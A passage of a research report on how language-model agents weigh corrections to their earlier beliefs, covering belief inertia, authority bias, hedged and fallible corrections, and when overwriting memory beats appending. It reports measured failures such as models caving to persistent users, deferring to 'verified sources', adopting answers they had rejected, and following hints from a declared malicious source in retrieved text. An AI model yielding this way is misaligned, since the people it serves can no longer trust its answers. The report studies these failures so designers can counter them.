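In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Ni, the model received one correction and then answered. A working agent gets new information at every step, often without a label marking it as a contradiction. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a text simulation. One agent looking for a knife saw one on a table but went on to search the drawer because it believed it still had to find one. Among agents trained on demonstrations, this kind of oversight occurred in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones.

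To find out what the agents believed, the researchers collected 100 such cases and interrupted each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key was in the box. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at three points. Before acting, the agent had no firm view. After choosing an action but before seeing the result, it had a strong and wrong expectation. Seeing the result changed this expectation only slightly, and the agent kept acting on the expectation. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. The agent had inferred the old belief from its own action and the belief wasn't stored in any notes, so overwriting a file would not have removed it.

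They then added a description of the true situation to the agent's history without deleting anything. The agent's belief became correct and its success rate rose markedly, so an appended correction can work if it is explicit. But the researchers used only true corrections and selected cases where the agent was wrong, so the result concerns only the correction rate.

The paper's remedy makes the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and rewrite its belief state. On unfamiliar tasks, this raised the success rate of a small model trained by reinforcement learning from 70.8% to 79.1%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had no extra training, rose from 47.6% to 49.8%. When DeepSeek was instead asked to reflect several times, it used more tokens and succeeded 46.3% of the time. A soft update might benefit from a similar step that makes the agent explicitly compare the old claim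 with the correction, instead of just finding both in its notes.

Agents can also give way too easily while the evidence for their original view is still in front of them. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 238 tasks with conflicting information from users, tools and general knowledge. In one task, a database listed a contact's current phone number and an old number marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly concluded that the old number had expired, but when the simulated user kept insisting on it, models including GPT-5.1 reversed their conclusion and used it. On the set of tasks that included this one, success rates ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures don't show how often models gave in to the user, because the failures include models that never noticed the conflict. The results still suggest that the strong protection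 Ni found against a single remark may not hold when a user persists.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether models can undo what they concluded from earlier evidence when that evidence is corrected. In its benchmark, BeliefTrack, the model must list every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. Suppose the possible rules are "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model learns that the triple 8, 3, 1 follows the hidden rule. Only the second rule fits. If a message marked as a correction then says that the triple does not follow the rule, the model must drop the second rule, since the sum is 12, and bring back the first.

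The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. In a *failed stay*, the model abandons a view that the evidence still supports. In a *failed update*, it doesn't reach the right view after a correction. In a *failed isolation*, irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority, lead it to a wrong view when it would otherwise have reached the right one. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on the rule task, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for tracking the evidence. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed, so the rates for single runs would be lower.

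| Type of failure | Original model | With instructions to track beliefs | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% |
| Failed update | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Failed isolation | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% |

The corrections were explicit and always right, yet the original model often failed to apply them. Failures became more common as the gap between the original evidence and its correction grew. When the researchers asked models to rank all the hypotheses, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. The original evidence was still in the conversation, which may have contributed, but Xu and colleagues did not test removing it.

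Instructions to discard evidence that a correction had invalidated and to reconsider hypotheses already ruled out did not help much. Training worked far better and reduced all three kinds of failure. This shows better judgement, because a model that had only become more willing to change its mind would have had more failed stays. Some of the improvement carried over to a different task. After training only on the rule task, the model's rate of failed updates in diagnosing faulty circuits fell from 62.7% to 21.4%. Both tasks are artificial, with few possible answers and evidence that is easy to distinguish from noise, so corrections to ordinary notes may be harder to handle.

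### How much models differ

Yield rates vary widely between models. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then asked them again with a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate under 1%, compared with 45% for Qwen3.5-27B, according to Ni. The second prompt did not include the model's first answer, so these rates correspond to the first row of Ni's table.

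Gemini 3.1 Pro's result could mean that it recognises false claims or that it disregards all notes of this kind. The experiment tested only wrong notes, so telling these explanations apart would require measuring how often correct notes lead Gemini to fix its wrong answers. Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce models' agreement with wrong sources by removing a pattern in their internal activity associated with endorsements. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement with wrong sources on trivia fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but they did not test whether the altered model still benefited from correct sources, so it is similarly unclear whether it had become more discerning or just ignored sources.

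Most of the models yielded less to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a source giving the same wrong answer. To test whether models process the two cases differently, Kumar and Chopra separately removed the internal activity associated with each. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the activity for sources reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the activity for users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a false correction from a search tool or a checking model, and a yield rate measured with one kind of corrector can't be assumed to hold for another.

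Larger models aren't necessarily better at weighing evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), researchers led models to the same estimate in different ways, such as showing them outcomes or just telling them a rate, and then gave them all the same sixteen new observations. In five of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far when the model had reached it one way rather than another. The largest models were no closer to the ideal update than the smallest. So if an agent writes only "the failure rate is 30%" in its notes, the note doesn't show how much new evidence it should take to change that figure. In *BayesBench* (2026), by contrast, larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a series of clues. But the seven open models tested there also strayed from rational updating along the way, sometimes in ways that the accuracy of their final answers didn't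 reveal.

### What a visible old claim changes

Ni's experiment gives the most direct estimate of the effect of leaving the old claim in view. The table below shows how many percentage points each rate fell compared with showing nothing. A drop is good for the yield rate but bad for the correction rate.

| What stayed in view | Fall in yield rate, bare corrections | Fall in correction rate, bare corrections | Fall in yield rate, with arguments | Fall in correction rate, with arguments |
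|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning and answer | 26 | 57 | 20 | 24 |
| The same text, quoted | 27 | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| Own answer only | 19 | 36 | 9 | 5 |

When corrections came without arguments, a visible claim mostly made the model reluctant to change its answer, whether the correction was right or wrong. The model kept more of its right answers, but it also accepted fewer right corrections, and the second effect was larger. The yield rate also had less room to fall, since it started at 27.6%. When the corrections came with arguments, the benefit and the harm were closer in size, and for quoted reasoning the benefit was larger. The differences between the rows are uncertain because the test was small, and the yield and correction rates come from different sets of answers.

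These figures probably understate the difference between a soft and a hard update. With nothing in view, the model still had the question and had been told that the answer came from another participant, so it could work the problem out again. It rejected 72% of bare wrong corrections that way. An agent that reads "The number is 72" in its overwritten notes isn't told that the number came from someone else, and may use it without checking.

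Soft updates therefore look most promising when the notes keep the reasoning behind the old claim and the corrector explains its own reasoning. *ExComm* meets the second condition because its checker describes how it verified each ruling. A user who only says "no, it's 72" gives no reasoning, and an agent with a page of reasoning behind its answer may well ignore that user even when the user is right.

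## Whether labelling a correction as fallible changes what the model does

In a soft update, designers warn the agent that the correction may be wrong so that it will give the correction less weight and check it before using it. In recent experiments, wording that expressed doubt reduced the influence of a wrong claim, but much of that influence remained. Nothing suggests that such wording weakens the influence of wrong corrections more than that of right ones.

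### Doubt in the wording

Ni tested hedging on 300 exam questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven preliminary attempts. Each prompt included a note supporting the wrong option that the model was most likely to choose. The note read either "The answer is B" or "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure". It came from the session organiser, a named professor of the subject or another participant, and some notes added a persuasive false argument. Without a note, the model got about 1% of the questions wrong.

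Confident wording caused 16 percentage points more errors than hedged wording when the note stood alone, and 27 more when it came with a false argument. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant added about 10 points in the first case and 25 in the second. The two authorities, the professor and the organiser, differed by less than two points. When the note came just before the model's answer, the error rate was 6.6% for a hedged claim from another participant and 49.9% for a confident claim from the organiser.

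The table gives rough error rates for each wording, worked out from the averages that Ni reports.

| Wrong note | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | about 7% | about 24% |
| False argument | about 43% | about 70% |

Labelling a correction as possibly wrong removed about two thirds of the errors when the note gave no reasons, but only about 40% when it gave reasons. A checker that explains its rulings can therefore still mislead an agent badly, even if every ruling carries that label.

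*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of wording the same false claims, which contradicted facts the models knew. Across 16 models, hedging (London "might be" the capital of France) and attributing the belief to someone ("My brother believes") were less persuasive than the average wording. Citing an authority, writing formally and giving a command ("Remember that") were more persuasive. Adding "definitely" made no reliable difference. A note that begins "a checker believes" should therefore be less persuasive than one that begins "remember that". The models were fairly small (at most 30 billion parameters), and the larger ones were generally harder to persuade.

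Both experiments added doubtful wording only to wrong claims. They show that this wording prevents some errors, but they do not measure how many good corrections it would cause a model to ignore.

### Stated accuracy and explicit warnings

A system can also describe the corrector's reliability in its own words, which is closer to what a soft update does. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* on small reasoning models (2 to 4 billion parameters). They added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option exam questions and sampled each model's answer hundreds of times, with and without the hint. The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was right.

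On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about the same factor whether the model started out doubtful or fairly confident. Under Bayes' rule, that factor should depend on the source's reliability. A dog's hint multiplied the odds by at least seven in the Qwen and Gemma models. A friend's hint had almost the same effect, and a professor's had a larger one.

The researchers then told the models how often the source was right. At 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, a hint carries no information, and at 0% it rules out the option it names. Both models still moved towards the suggested option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the strength of the hint by about 360. The actual factors were about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

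The models did respond to a plain rejection. When a professor said the answer was not X, the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemma. So when a claim is known to be wrong, a system should record that directly instead of giving the claim's source a low score.

Guo and colleagues placed hints inside a mock retrieved passage and told the model not to trust it. The warning cut the odds of the model giving the suggested answer by a factor of roughly 3 to 7, but the model was still considerably more likely to give that answer than it was without the hint. Even a suggestion attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds by about half. In some of the reasoning traces they examined, the model rejected the suggestion because of the stated motive, while in others it treated the suggestion as an instruction.

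Larger models may respond differently to such descriptions. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B took the adviser's stated accuracy into account but still gave the advice too much weight.

Training could produce this kind of deference. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. The researchers don't claim that the commercial models became deferential in this way.

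*Can LLMs Take Retrieved Information with a Grain of Salt?* (Shayegh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models adjusted their answers to the stated certainty of retrieved text. The models misread expressions of certainty, trusted complex passages too much, and had trouble recalling what they already knew after reading an uncertain passage. The last problem matters most for soft updates, because an uncertain suggestion can displace a model's earlier knowledge even when the model should fall back on that knowledge.

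The researchers reduced the errors by 25% on average, without retraining, by reminding the model of its prior knowledge, restating the certainty and simplifying the passage. The reminder resembles keeping the old claim next to the correction, but the average doesn't show how much each of the three steps contributed. Nous, the memory system described earlier, instead converts the wording into a probability that ordinary software can calculate with.

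### The cost of doubting every correction

If a soft update puts the same warning on every correction, the warning makes the agent less willing to accept any of them but can't help it tell which are right. For example, an unlabelled correction might multiply the odds of the suggested value by 20, and a correction with a warning by only 5. These numbers are illustrative, but the reduction is within the range that Guo and colleagues measured.

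| Correction | Chance of giving the suggested value with no correction | With an unlabelled correction | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the agent is fairly sure of the right value | 2% | 29% | 9% |
| Right, but the agent leans towards a wrong value | 20% | 83% | 56% |

The warning stops the agent from adopting the wrong value in about 20 cases out of 100, but it also makes the agent lose the right value in about 28 out of 100. Which effect matters more depends on how often each situation arises. A warning would work better if it varied with the source, so that a calculator's result carried less doubt than a model's guess. But the small models barely distinguished a source described as 5% accurate from one described as 95% accurate, so a designer would need to check that the agent responds to the difference.

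Even with the same warning, a model may be much easier to sway on some claims than on others. In all three models that Guo and colleagues tested, a friend's hint tended to have a large effect on the same questions as a dog's hint, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The models' answers to some questions therefore seem easy to sway, whoever gives the hint. The pattern was weaker for the malicious source, with correlations of about 0.5.

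A warning could still be useful by prompting the agent to check the correction. An agent that recalculates a total can accept a right correction and reject a wrong one, which it can't do by trusting all corrections less. The models in the hedging and hint experiments had no tools for looking anything up, so those experiments provide little evidence about this benefit.

### Where the correction should stand and whether it should give reasons

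Ni also tested the same wrong note in three positions in the prompt: at the end of the system message (the standing instructions at the start), at the top of the user's message before the question, and after the answer options, just before the model replied. The table shows how often the model answered wrongly, averaged over hedged and confident notes from the organiser and another participant. The approximate figures are calculated from the differences Ni reports.

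| Position of the note | No argument | False argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 10.9% | about 62% |
| Before the question | about 14% | 67.2% |
| After the options | 21.7% | 40.4% |

A bare wrong claim did the most harm just before the answer, while a false argument did the most harm before the question. The first two rows differ by only a few points, so the note's position relative to the question mattered much more than whether it was in the system message or the user's message. Both patterns held when Ni used independently written prompts. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that an argument read first shapes how the model understands the question, while a bare claim works mainly because the model has just read it when it answers.

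If the result carries over to agents, a correction without reasons should go early in the prompt, and a correction with reasons should go late, after the task and the old claim. Notes that an agent reads before each step put explained corrections early, so the agent sees the argument before it turns to the next question. A system could instead show the explanation after the agent has worked out its own answer. Ni cites a consistent finding by Ping and colleagues that fabricated sources made models more likely to go along with a user when the sources appeared with the question, and less likely when they appeared after the model had answered.

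This advice reduces the harm from wrong corrections but might also reduce the benefit of right ones. Ni found that right notes with true explanations caused no errors in any position, but the model nearly always answered those questions correctly anyway. Finding the best position would require testing right corrections in each position on questions the model first answers wrong.

The case for including reasons is stronger. A false argument raised errors in every position. But in Ni's replay experiment, where the model could see its earlier work, a true explanation raised acceptance of right corrections much more than a false argument raised acceptance of wrong ones. Agents can also check the reasons, as they did in *ExComm* when they spotted the checker's confusion over units. The added length doesn't explain the gain, because when Ni replaced the false argument with unrelated everyday sentences,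 the model made 4 to 7 points fewer errors than with the bare note.

The order of the two claims can also matter. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open models two documents that disagreed about a biomedical question. Reversing the documents' order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the models' answers. A memory that always lists the correction after the old claim may therefore unintentionally favour one of them. A designer can check for this by running the same conflicts in both orders and counting how many answers change.

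### Naming the author and showing the evidence

Labels can change how a model rates a claim without changing what the model does about it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, showed models the same proposed answer and attributed it either to the model itself or to another assistant. Across 40 model versions, the average reliability rating was about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answer was attributed to the model itself.

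When asked for a corrected answer instead of a rating, all 34 versions in the comparison fixed every wrong answer under both labels, so this test could not show a difference between the labels. In a separate test on public reasoning questions, where 18 versions did make mistakes, accuracy after seeing a wrong answer differed by only about 0.1 percentage points between the two labels. A designer who tests a warning by asking the model how reliable a claim seems could therefore see an effect that does not appear in the agent's actions.

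This result doesn't contradict the effect of authority that Ni found, because the label "another assistant" doesn't imply expertise. It is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where a visible answer influenced the model only if it was presented as the model's own. The type of question may again explain the difference, since a model can work through a reasoning problem again but can't do that for a latitude.

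A bad suggestion can still mislead an agent that is able to check it. Satla and Nagaraj also asked models to find the most valuable location on 96 maps. In some runs, each prompt repeated a suggested route without indicating whether it was good. When the model could see only nearby locations, a good route helped, raising GPT-4.1-mini's successes from 31 out of 192 to all 192. But a route to a less valuable location hurt performance even when the model could see the whole map and every reward.

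| Model, with the full map visible | No route suggested | Misleading route suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 136 of 192 | 100 of 192 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 153 of 192 | 127 of 192 |

The harm was concentrated where the misleading route and a good route started with different moves. On those maps, success fell by 45 percentage points for Command A and 34 for GPT-4.1-mini. Where the two routes began the same way, the misleading one raised success by 7 points for both models, perhaps because its first moves led in the right direction. (A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran out of space in most of its full-map runs, so its results say little about advice.)

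The map test included no warning about the suggested route, but a smaller test included one about a wrong destination. In its 24 situations, GPT-4.1-mini had already reached the less valuable location. With no further information, it made only legal moves in 5 runs and never found the best location. When told that a better reward existed, it made only legal moves in 23 runs but found the best location only once. With the full map, it found the best location 18 times. Telling an agent that something is wrong can keep it working on the problem, but in this test the model usually needed the map to find the best location.

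### Developers' rules and measured behaviour

Developers can also tell a model in general terms how to treat what it reads. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out factors for Claude to weigh, so that it can decide sensibly in cases that fixed rules would miss. Under the constitution, Claude must balance the needs of three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as tool integrations.

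Users are on this list of principals and web pages aren't, but the list concerns whom Claude should help, not whose facts are right. A document can easily be more accurate than the person who shares it, so an approach based on judgement depends on the model's ability to tell good information from bad.

Many models lack that ability. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models from three families. Most relied more on claims in documents than on claims from users, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened this preference. Kumar and Chopra similarly found that most models yielded more to a wrong source than to a wrong user who claimed expertise. Most of the 27 models also couldn't reliably tell helpful claims from harmful ones, whether the claims came from documents or users. Further training on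 varied combinations of sources significantly improved this. Similarly, training on BeliefTrack taught a model when to change its mind after instructions had failed to.

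## How accurate the corrector must be for overwriting to pay

Whether to overwrite depends on how often the corrector is right and how well the agent tells right corrections from wrong ones. A short calculation, original to this report, shows when overwriting becomes better than appending.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a correction conflicts with an agent's old claim and that exactly one of the two is right. The outcome depends on three rates:

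- r, the probability that the corrector is right
- h, the correction rate, or how often the agent accepts a right correction
- f, the yield rate, or how often the agent accepts a wrong correction

After a hard update, the agent uses the corrected value, so it ends up right with probability r. After a soft update, it can end up right by accepting a right correction or by keeping a right claim when the correction is wrong:

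hard update: r

soft update: r·h + (1 − r)(1 − f)

A soft update saves some right claims from wrong corrections but wastes some right corrections. It comes out ahead when it saves more than it wastes, so when (1 − r)(1 − f) > r(1 − h). Solving for r gives

r < (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + (1 − h))

For an agent that accepts 90% of right corrections and 30% of wrong ones (h = 0.9, f = 0.3), the threshold is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. The table shows how often this agent ends up right under both policies and under a third policy of ignoring every correction.

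| Corrector right (r) | Hard update | Soft update | Ignore corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 74% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 82% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% | 25% |
| 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 89% | 5% |

A soft update beats ignoring corrections when r·h > (1 − r)·f, which for this agent means r > 25%. Alballa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *COMED*, prove an equivalent condition for systems in which a second model can revise the first model's answer. Consulting the second model helps when it turns more wrong answers right than right answers wrong.

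If the agent accepts right and wrong corrections equally often (h = f), the threshold drops to 50%. For example, if the agent accepts 80% of all corrections from a corrector that is right 75% of the time, the agent is right in 65% of conflicts, compared with 75% if it always overwrote. Such an agent chooses at random between accepting and ignoring corrections, so it can't beat the better of those two policies. The immediate gain from a soft update therefore depends on the gap between h and f.

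The formula counts only the agent's next use of the claim, so it leaves out the chance that someone later restores a claim that a soft update preserved. It also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If deleting a true allergy record from a medical assistant would do ten times as much harm as keeping a false one, each right claim saved should count ten times. The threshold for the agent in the table would then be 7/(7 + 0.1), or 98.6%.

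### Thresholds from measured rates

Ni's replay experiment, described earlier, gives both rates for Qwen3.5-27B when the model can see its earlier answer. These rates imply that overwriting would do better than appending if the corrector's accuracy were above the following thresholds.

| What stayed in view | Correction without reasons | Correction with an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning and answer | 56% | 74% |
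| The same text, quoted as someone else's | 64% | 81% |
| Own answer only | 62% | 87% |

When corrections came without reasons, the model ignored so many right ones that overwriting would work better than appending even if the corrector were right only somewhat more than half the time. When corrections came with arguments, the model accepted far more of the right ones, so the corrector would have to be more accurate for overwriting to be the better choice.

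These thresholds are rough because the test was small and the two rates come from different sets of questions. Ni measured the yield rate on questions the model had first answered correctly and the correction rate on questions it had first answered incorrectly, which were probably harder. The formula needs both rates for the same kind of conflict.

Models can correct errors much more often when they know they are supposed to fix something. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing a condition in code. They asked models to improve the answers, with or without accurate feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. If both models, given feedback,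 also accepted 30% of wrong corrections, overwriting would be better than appending only if the corrector were right more than 94% of the time for Gemini and 76% for Qwen. The 30% is an assumption, because the test included no wrong feedback.

### Accuracy in conflicts

The probability r applies only to cases where the corrector and the old claim disagree, and it can be far lower than the corrector's overall accuracy. Suppose old claims are right 90% of the time, an independent corrector is right 95% of the time, and each question has two possible answers. Out of 1,000 claims:

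| | Corrector right | Corrector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim right | 855 | 45 |
| Old claim wrong | 95 | 5 |

The model and the corrector disagree on 140 claims, and the corrector is right on 95 of them, or 68%, well below the 87.5% threshold. Overwriting would leave 950 of the 1,000 claims right, and a soft update with the same h and f as before would leave about 972 right.

The corrector's odds of being right in a conflict equal its overall odds divided by the old claim's odds, here 19 divided by 9. To be right in 87.5% of conflicts (odds of 7 to 1), the corrector would need overall odds of 63 to 1, or an accuracy of 98.4%. If the old claims were right only 60% of the time, an accuracy of 91.3% would be enough. So the more accurate the agent's old claims are, the more accurate a corrector must be before overwriting is worthwhile.

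If the agent and the corrector make the same mistake in 40 of the 1,000 cases instead of 5, with their overall accuracies unchanged, they disagree in only 70 cases. The corrector is right in 60 of those, or 86%. It looks more trustworthy when the two disagree, but 40 errors now produce no disagreement. The soft update's advantage almost disappears, with 951 right claims against 950.

Correctors similar to the agent are more likely to share its mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It found that models better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Checking helped most when the solver and the checker came from different families, and least when a model checked its own work.

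When a question has many possible answers, both claims can be wrong. Suppose the old claim is right 40% of the time, the corrector is right 50% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never coincide. Out of 100 cases, they agree on the right answer in 20. In the other 80:

- the corrector alone is right in 30
- the old claim alone is right in 20
- neither is right in 30

Overwriting gives the right answer in 30 of those 80 conflicts. With the same h and f, a soft update gives it in 41, even if the agent only ever picks one of the two claims. It can do better if the conflict prompts the agent to find a third answer. Alballa and colleagues had two small models exchange summaries of their reasoning on medical exam questions. The exchange produced the right answer to 23.1% of the questions that both models had first got wrong, and to 14.2% of those that neither model had answered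 correctly in any of its four attempts. The questions were multiple-choice, so luck may explain some of these successes.

### How models combine a correction with their own view

Treating h and f as fixed is a simplification, because a model's response also depends on what it already believes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this in over ten million trials with twelve open models, using problems from eight areas, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. On the same problems, they tested whether a model could find the answer alone, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer when a user or tool supplied it. They also measured how probable the model considered each candidate answer before anyone proposed it.

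They summarise the results in a law, which in simplified form is

log odds after = w × log odds before + push

The odds compare the proposed answer with an alternative. The weight w is how much the model keeps of its earlier view, and the push is the extra support an answer gets from being proposed. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one correction took the odds on the old claim from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 4, so the agent should keep its claim. With w = 0.5, the original odds shrink to their square root, 3 to 1, and the correction lowers them to 3 to 4, so the agent switches. A low weight therefore makes a model give up right answers that it had good reason to keep.

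The weight also depends on who proposes the answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed it and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and it was lower for tools in all nine models. Users were more persuasive when they cited a tool. Models accepted wrong answers more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points.

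Models accepted mistakes more often when they were likely to make those mistakes themselves. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to a problem, then proposed either that answer or another wrong one of similar size. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own common mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong answers 6.4% of the time. The yield rate is therefore highest for errors that a similar model would make, which is another reason to choose a corrector unlike the agent.

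In these trials, the model's earlier view existed only as internal probabilities, and the prompt contained no old answer. A soft update keeps the old claim in the prompt, which makes models less likely to change their answers. We therefore can't use the weights directly to predict h and f for an agent reading its notes.

### Why the same evidence helps weak models and harms strong ones

A wrong suggestion does little harm if the model would probably have failed alone, but it can replace a right answer if the model would have succeeded. Kawada and Kellis showed models wrong answers that were close to the truth. These near misses raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the models almost never solved, perhaps because they showed roughly where the answer lay. They cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems the models usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems the models always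 solved.

The *reliability frontier* is how often a source must be right before reading it improves on working alone:

required reliability = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

Here G is the model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after seeing a right answer, and P₋ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. For the problems with G = 76.3% and P₋ = 22.4%, the source must be right at least 74% of the time, assuming that a right answer would raise accuracy to 95%. On problems that the model always solves, no source can help, and only a perfect one could avoid doing harm. On the hardest problems, the required reliability is below zero, because even a source that is always slightly wrong raises the model's accuracy.

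This reliability differs from r because it counts every answer the source gives, including those that match the model's own. The calculation also compares reading a source with not reading it, while the break-even formula compares two ways of recording a correction. In both calculations, the source must be more accurate as the agent improves.

For each of the nine models, the reliability required of the corrector ranged from below zero on hard problems to about 95% or more on easier ones, although one model's highest point in a summary of the frontier was 68%.

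A source with a fixed error rate can therefore help an agent on some problems and harm it on others, so no rule based on the source alone is ideal. Still, always reading a source that was right 80% of the time lost at most 9.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ideal policy, while never reading it lost 18 to 35 points.

People also seem to gain more than they lose from consulting a fallible source. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered exam questions alone, then again with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, the condition that Alballa and colleagues prove implies that the help raises the accuracy of anyone who is wrong more than about 16% of the time alone. The results don't separate good AI advice from bad, so we can't calculate h or f for people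 from them.

### Adopting answers that the model has rejected

A soft update is meant to let the agent check the correction, but a model can find that an answer is wrong and still use it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. The model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds.

The researchers asked twelve models to judge proposed solutions that broke a condition, and let them work through each one before answering. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of these solutions. But when a user or tool suggested the same solutions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the invalid solutions, even though it had rejected them all when asked to judge them.

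Part of the explanation may be that the models had no better solution of their own. Ministral-3B, for instance, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. This version of the checking test also included no valid solutions, so it could not rule out that some models tended to call any solution invalid. But in a separate test of single conditions, most models did better than chance at telling valid cases from invalid ones. In physics and biology problems, models also adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

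Most models did little checking before answering. On the physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short, and 21% when it was long. The amount of working may depend on a problem's difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer working caused the lower rate.

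So for a soft update, the ability to spot a bad correction doesn't guarantee a low yield rate. A designer could run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software withhold any correction that fails, so that the result is always used.

### How accurate checkers are

A checker usually starts a correction by rejecting a claim, so the important figure is the share of its rejections that are justified. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers used to train language models. One of those studies measured the error rates of two checkers on a set of maths problems. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates.

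| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Justified rejections if 60% of answers are right | Justified rejections if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 87% | 52% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 73% | 31% |

When most answers are right, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than detected errors. A corrector would have an even lower r, because it must also supply the right replacement.

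When a checker that uses fixed rules rejects a correct answer, the problem is often only the answer's form. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. Replacing "1/2" with "0.5" does no harm, but marking "1/2" as wrong could send an agent looking for another answer. Tests of computer programs, by contrast, tend to accept programs that are wrong.

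Checks written by AI models reject many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. If 90% of solutions were valid, a checker with the best of both rates would still be right in only about 26% of its rejections.

Some specialised checkers do better. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) uses language models to look for mistakes in mathematical descriptions of planning problems. Between 75% and 97% of its warnings were justified, depending on the type of mistake and the checking method. These figures also depend on how common mistakes were in the test.

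Direct measurements on conflicts are rarer. In experiments by Alballa and colleagues, when a second model firmly and consistently disagreed with the first, the first had been confidently wrong in 58.6% to 72.1% of cases. The second model may have been wrong in some of those cases too. Discussion between the models turned right answers into wrong ones on 7.7% of medical questions when every ambiguous case went straight to discussion. This fell to 4.1% when the system asked the second model first and started a discussion only if it firmly disagreed, and the number of wrong answers corrected hardly changed.

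In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a system for checking mathematical proofs disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 17 proofs, and people who inspected them found that the system was right on only 4. With so few cases, the true rate at which it is right when the two disagree could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. *ExComm* doesn't report its checker's error rate, so its results can't be compared with the break-even point.

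A checker's accuracy can also fall as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without an answer key caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Adding more checkers may help less than expected. In another study they cite, nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

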